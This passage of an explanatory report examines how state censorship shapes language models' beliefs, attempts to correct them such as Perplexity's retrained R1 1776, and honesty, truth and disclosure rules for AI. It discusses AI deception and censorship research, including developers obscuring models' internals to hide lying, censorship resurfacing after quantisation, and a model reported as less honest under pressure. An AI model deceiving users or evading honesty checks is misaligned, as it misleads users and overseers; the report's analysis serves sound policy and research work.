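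Anyone who has a document can use this method, even with a model whose weights are secret. The correction lasts only as long as the document is in the prompt, so the next user gets the old answer. A state can also make the document hard to obtain or require chatbot companies to filter conversations. Naseh and colleagues found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive questions when run on their own machines, but that the official website was much stricter.

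With web search, a model can find contrary documents on its own, including ones the user doesn't know about. But behind China's Great Firewall, a search for an event may return dozens of copies of one scripted article, which is close to the worst case for a model that is swayed by repetition.

Training can make a model less susceptible to repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. This training, combined with an instruction to consider the credibility of sources, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent. It wouldn't help if every source gave the official account.

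The company that runs the service normally chooses the search engine, so a state can control search by regulating that company. Someone who runs an open model abroad can connect it to an uncensored search engine. A user inside the country would also need a way around the firewall.

### Further training on other sources

Further training changes the model itself, so the correction doesn't depend on what is in each prompt. The most relevant evidence comes from the experiments that implanted false claims. If training on a few thousand varied documents can make a model believe that Kansas voters removed abortion protections, training on a few thousand accurate ones should be able to correct a model that already believes it.

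A true account of a censored event might be harder to implant than this suggests, because training was less effective at implanting claims that conflicted with what models had already learned. A model trained on official history may treat the claim that the army fired on civilians as implausible. But a true account can explain facts that the official one doesn't, such as a sudden arms embargo. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a belief that came from a state's text.

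To retrain a model, you need its weights or a developer that lets customers fine-tune it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. You also need enough computing power. A model with eight billion weights takes a modest amount, but Naseh and colleagues consider retraining the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, beyond academic resources. With closed models, it may be unclear what needs correcting. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether such a model's censorship comes from its weights or from a separate filter.

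A state can stop its own companies from retraining their models in this way, and can keep corrected models off the domestic market. It can also have the developer train the next release on more official text, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### What happened when Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1

The best-known attempt to correct a Chinese model is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and gathered 40,000 user prompts about them in several languages. It then trained DeepSeek-R1 on questions with factual answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* (2025) notes that the licence lets anyone download and reuse the retrained model.

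Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". But the test it reports, on more than 1,000 examples, measured how often the model evaded questions or gave sanitised answers. A model could pass this test by answering frankly, even if its facts were wrong.

Naseh and colleagues put 10,030 sensitive questions to R1 1776, and it answered all of them, so the retraining clearly removed the refusals and slogans. For 600 of the questions, they then had two OpenAI models judge whether R1 1776's answer was more accurate than one they had managed to get from the original R1. One model chose the original R1's answer 58 per cent of the time, and the other chose it 62.5 per cent of the time.

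In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08. The original R1 correctly traced his activism to the late 1970s and said that he had signed the charter. Perplexity's training answers may have contained details that R1 had never learned, which would teach the model to supply details whether or not it had learned them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because both judges were language models that had to pick a winner even when the answers were about equally good.

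These results suggest that R1 already had much of the information. Perplexity mostly removed the suppression, so R1 1776 is weak evidence about whether training on correct answers can change a false belief. Cooney raises the same problem about training on false statements. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may only learn to produce the words as a reflex. Likewise, a model that believes nobody died could learn to say that soldiers killed protesters without changing its belief. Training on varied documents seems more likely to change the belief, because training on short, repetitive statements changed what models said much more than how they used the information.

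Researchers could test this by training a sincerely mistaken model on correct answers about the killings and then checking whether its explanation of the arms embargo also changes.

Corrections of this kind may also be fragile. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried and failed to bring the censorship back in a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. But a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, again gave refusals in line with the Party's position. Compressing the model was enough to undo part of the correction.

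## Should rules ask AI systems for honesty or for truth?

Rules probably have to require both honesty and truthfulness, because each requirement has a weakness that the other lacks. An honesty rule can be applied without an official deciding what happened in June 1989, but a model that is sincerely mistaken would pass. A truthfulness rule would catch that model, but someone has to decide what is true, and the state that shaped the training text may insist on deciding.

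An honesty rule needs a different kind of judge, one who decides what a model believes. Evans and colleagues point out that a developer who wanted a model to lie could make its internals so hard to interpret that nobody could prove it was lying. A certifier could respond by approving only designs whose honesty it can check, but some developers would then not seek certification. A truth rule avoids this difficulty because an auditor can compare a statement with the evidence without examining the model's internals.

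### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues don't want to penalise every false statement. They propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Why the system made the statement doesn't matter. One version of the test goes roughly like this:

1. Work out what the statement claims. If it is ambiguous, weight each reading by how likely a listener is to understand it that way.
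2. Have evaluators score its accuracy from 0 to 1, using all the known evidence, including evidence that emerged later.
3. Have a set of benchmark AI systems score the same statement.
4. If both scores fall below a threshold, the statement is a negligent falsehood.

The benchmark represents the information a system could have had. The test doesn't depend on how capable the accused system was, because companies could otherwise escape blame by deploying weak ones. If a developer should reasonably have given its system some information, the developer is plausibly as responsible as if it had done so. A company therefore can't delete every account of the killings and then use its model's ignorance as a defense.

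But the result depends heavily on who supplies the evaluators and the benchmark. The scores below are invented. The evaluators' score comes first, and the threshold is 0.3.

| Evaluators | Benchmark trained on | "Nobody died" | "Soldiers killed protesters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Text from many countries | 0.02, 0.05: violation | 0.98, 0.95: allowed |
| Independent | Official text | 0.02, 0.90: allowed | 0.98, 0.10: allowed |
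| Chosen by the state | Text from many countries | 0.95, 0.05: allowed | 0.05, 0.95: allowed |
| Chosen by the state | Official text | 0.95, 0.90: allowed | 0.05, 0.10: violation |

A violation requires two low scores, so a state that controls only one half of the process can get its falsehood excused but can't get the truth punished. If it controls both halves, it can also get the truth punished. Evans and colleagues suggest training the benchmark systems to approximate the evaluators' scores, so a state that chose the evaluators would probably end up controlling both halves.

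The standard allows for uncertainty. A model would break the rule by flatly stating that nobody died, but probably not by attributing the claim to official reports and adding that it has no other source. Slanted answers would also comply.

### Two developers

When a system states a falsehood, Evans and colleagues divide the blame among three parties: the developer, the "principal" who deploys or instructs the system, and outside sources that gave it misleading information. If the error came from an outside source that there was good reason to trust, they think nobody should be sanctioned. A developer who feeds misleading information to its own system is not excused in this way.

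Suppose a company removes every account of the killings from its training text because a ministry orders it to. The company is responsible, since it chose the training text. The ministry is at least as responsible, but no regulator in its own country will punish it, and a foreign regulator can punish only the company. It seems unfair to blame a company for obeying an order it couldn't refuse, but a foreign buyer can still reject the model for giving false answers, regardless of who is at fault.

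Suppose a developer abroad crawls the web and unknowingly collects thousands of state media articles from ordinary-looking sites. The developer can blame an outside source only if it had good reason to rely on the text. In 2021 a developer could say that nobody had measured the problem. That became much harder to say after Waight and colleagues published their studies in May 2026, at least for claims about Chinese leaders and institutions, where state text is most concentrated. The rule doesn't cover the newspaper that first printed the falsehood, because the proposal applies only to what AI systems say.

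Companies already disagree about who should be responsible for a model that somebody else trained. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes responses to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government. Palantir, which supplies software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. Nvidia objected to placing duties on publishers of open models, who may never handle government data. Each complaint is reasonable, but a rule about truth that accepted both would leave nobody responsible for the claims an open model produces on somebody else's platform.

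### Who is deceiving the user?

A sincerely mistaken model isn't dishonest, but it still misleads the user, often because somebody wanted it to. Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" without referring to belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for truth. To make this more precise, they suggest asking whether the system would have said something different if the speaker's interests had changed, and whether it would have said much the same thing if the facts had changed. If both are true, the statement counts as a lie.

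A model trained only on official text fits this pattern, except that the state benefits rather than the speaker. Its answer is that the army killed nobody in 1989, and its answer would be the same if that were true. If the government had decided to admit to 2,000 deaths, the model's answer would be 2,000. The answer depends on the government's preferences, although the model has none of its own in the matter.

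It therefore makes sense to attribute the deception to the people who chose the text knowing what it hid. The model is more like a pupil who repeats a textbook's false claims in an exam. Each person's responsibility depends on what they knew. An official who writes a keyword list may know exactly what it conceals, while an engineer who applies it may not know what many of the terms refer to.

After enough time, censorship may continue without anyone intending to deceive. An official who grew up with censored schoolbooks can add an old list of forbidden terms to a new standard and believe that the list blocks foreign slander. Everyone involved, including the model, is then sincere, so none of them would violate an honesty rule, but they could still violate a truth rule.

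### How a state could capture a truth standard

Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truth. They say someone could abuse a certification scheme to require "brainwashed" systems, or use rulings on individual statements as censorship. A party in power might appoint sympathetic judges, whose early rulings then become precedents or help decide which AI systems count as truthful enough to assist in later cases. The bias could last long after the party lost power.

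They suggest several safeguards:

- Let AI systems state almost any view with suitable caveats, including that the official judges would probably call it false. A ban on some opinion whatever its caveats is a warning sign.
- Base rulings on evidence and not on precedent, and keep reviewing them.
- Use several judging bodies, or a decentralised one on the model of Wikipedia. Having more bodies also makes it likelier that somebody captures at least one.

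These would help in a country with independent courts and a free press, but they offer little protection against a government that can appoint all the judges.

Critics also doubt that today's fact-checkers are a good model, because they have so much discretion over which statements to check, which experts to ask, and whether to read a politician's words literally or loosely. Two checkers who agree on the facts of 1989 can still reach opposite verdicts on the claim that nobody died at Tiananmen Square. Read literally, the claim concerns only the square itself, and a checker might score it 0.6. Read loosely, it denies the killings in Beijing, and the score might be 0.02. If the checker thinks 80 per cent of listeners will take it loosely, the weighted score is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.14, which is a violation at a threshold of 0.3. If the checker thinks only 20 per cent will, the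 score is about 0.48 and the claim passes.

Requiring caveats on controversial claims doesn't remove this discretion, since people also disagree about what is controversial. A captured standard could do more harm than no standard, because users would trust a certified model more.

One reply is that critics should compare a fact-checker's whole record with the alternatives, not just its worst cases. Most questions people ask aren't political, and a fact-checker that reduced errors about medicines or tax deadlines would do a lot of good. This is a fair defence of truth standards in general, but it's less reassuring about states. A government might care about only one question in a hundred, and a fact-checker could be right 99 per cent of the time while getting exactly those questions wrong.

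### Do honesty methods help the censor?

Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods developers use to make models safe work equally well for censorship, because nothing in them determines whose values they serve. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they compare three points at which someone can control a model:

| | Filtering pretraining data | Post-training | Controls while the model runs |
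|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining process | The weights | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of changing it | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the effect | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Censors don't rely on the deepest form of control alone, partly because it is also the most expensive. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's regulator has developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models answer safely. Developers also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, and about half of those concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

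The easiest way to control a model's answers is through its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before each conversation. Editing the prompt can change the model's behavior within minutes, but the effects are hard to limit to the intended answers. After Elon Musk promised to fix answers he disliked from his company's model Grok, an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" was among the changes that led it to praise Hitler.

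Ball and Hackemann are right that data filtering is harder to undo than the other two. Their claim that a model can't produce information missing from its pretraining unless someone supplies it later is a little too strong, since models can sometimes infer a missing fact from clues.

Honesty methods are a partial exception to their argument. A censor who relies on suppression has good reason to fear a method that makes models report what they believe, as the Qwen results showed. The exception doesn't cover facts that a censor removed before pretraining. A censor could also use honesty training privately to find out which facts had survived the filters, then remove them from the next model's training text.

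Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, because models without safeguards can do serious harm. Their remedies include releasing training policies and data to independent auditors, teaching users to expect manipulation, developing tests for suppression that cover many countries and work without the developer's cooperation, and preserving competition between models. Competition seems particularly useful where a truth rule would be dangerous, since a user can ask models from three countries about 1989 and compare their answers without an official deciding which is right. It helps much less where the state blocks foreign models, which they acknowledge is an easier way to censor than retraining one.

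### What rules and company policies ask for in 2026

China has a kind of truth rule. Its Interim Measures require providers to take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable, and to improve the truthfulness, accuracy and objectivity of their training data. The measures also forbid output that harms the country's image, but they give no guidance on what a provider should do when an accurate answer would cause such harm. The agencies that enforce the accuracy duty also enforce the political ones. This arrangement resembles the last row of the table of invented scores, with the state choosing the judges and shaping the text.

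The United States has a truth rule for the models its government buys. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires neutrality and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

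On its own, the first principle is fairly close to what Evans and colleagues wanted. But the order also treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a dogma that displaces truth, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to. Whether such concepts describe real things is partly a factual question, and the order already assumes an answer. Its political purpose was also explicit. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the president saying at the signing that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The think tank Brookings accused him of politicising AI and asked what freedom from "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice.

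Later documents have softened the wording. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance on applying the order, drops the mention of DEI from the neutrality principle. The final GSA clause goes further, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It removes the ban on partisan judgments and asks contractors only for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. But the clause also lets the government test a model for "truthfulness", "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend the model's use at any time. This gives officials a lot of discretion, though only over the government's own purchases.

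The order is in force and agencies are acting on it. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon told its buyers in an October memo compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract terms. It is less clear how strictly anyone will check compliance. Hickok (2026) criticised the OMB memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The OMB memo also doesn't require agencies to apply the principles to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, although it tells them to check such models before use. Many of the censored Chinese models are free to download, so some could fall under that exemption.

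Anthropic relies mainly on honesty in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. Anthropic calls this being truthful, but it is honesty in the sense used here. Anthropic also asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this puts it in tension with official scientific or government bodies.

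That instruction is almost the opposite of China's approach, because it gives no official the last word. It should help when a model has read both a ministry's denial and good evidence against it. If the model has read only the denial, it may well reason soundly from the evidence it has and still agree with the ministry. A company's principles also don't guarantee how its models behave. Mythos 5.1, for example, was less honest under pressure.

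### Disclosing the training data

A third approach is to make developers disclose what they trained on. An inspector can then count the state media articles in a corpus without having to judge whether they are true or determine what the model believes. Li et al. and Waight et al. have already counted such articles in open corpora.

Some rules already move in this direction. Ball and Hackemann note that the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their training methods and data to the authorities. The OMB memo lets US agencies ask vendors which training steps affected a model's factual accuracy, which training took place abroad and in which country, and what changes the vendor made to comply with any government other than the US federal one. An honest answer to the last question would expose a company that edited its data for a foreign government. But the question doesn't cover changes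 made to please the US federal government, which is a serious gap in a rule meant to protect truth from politics.

The GSA clause slightly rewards disclosure. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that a "Fully Open Model" is one whose design, weights, code and training data are all open to public inspection. Contractors don't have to pass some of the clause's terms on foreign ownership and control down to suppliers of these models. Will reports that models that publish only their weights don't get this exception. The clause exists mainly to protect government data, but it shows that a buyer can favour openness without judging a model's answers.

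Disclosure has drawbacks. Developers regard their data as a trade secret, and a published corpus would show censors which accounts they had missed. Disclosing data only to the authorities does not help when the authorities ordered the censorship. Ball and Hackemann also point out that a developer may be beyond the reach of any country that demands disclosure.

Publishing the corpus also reveals what a developer added more easily than what it removed. An inspector can search for 10,000 copies of a scripted article, but will notice that a memoir was deleted only if they already know to look for it. A disclosure rule would therefore have to cover the filters as well, including the keyword lists, the rejected sources and the reasons for rejecting them. Those records would show what a government wanted to hide, so the governments that filter most are the least likely to allow their publication.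 Foreign buyers could still ask for the records and treat a refusal as a reason to test the model's answers on that country's history much more thoroughly.
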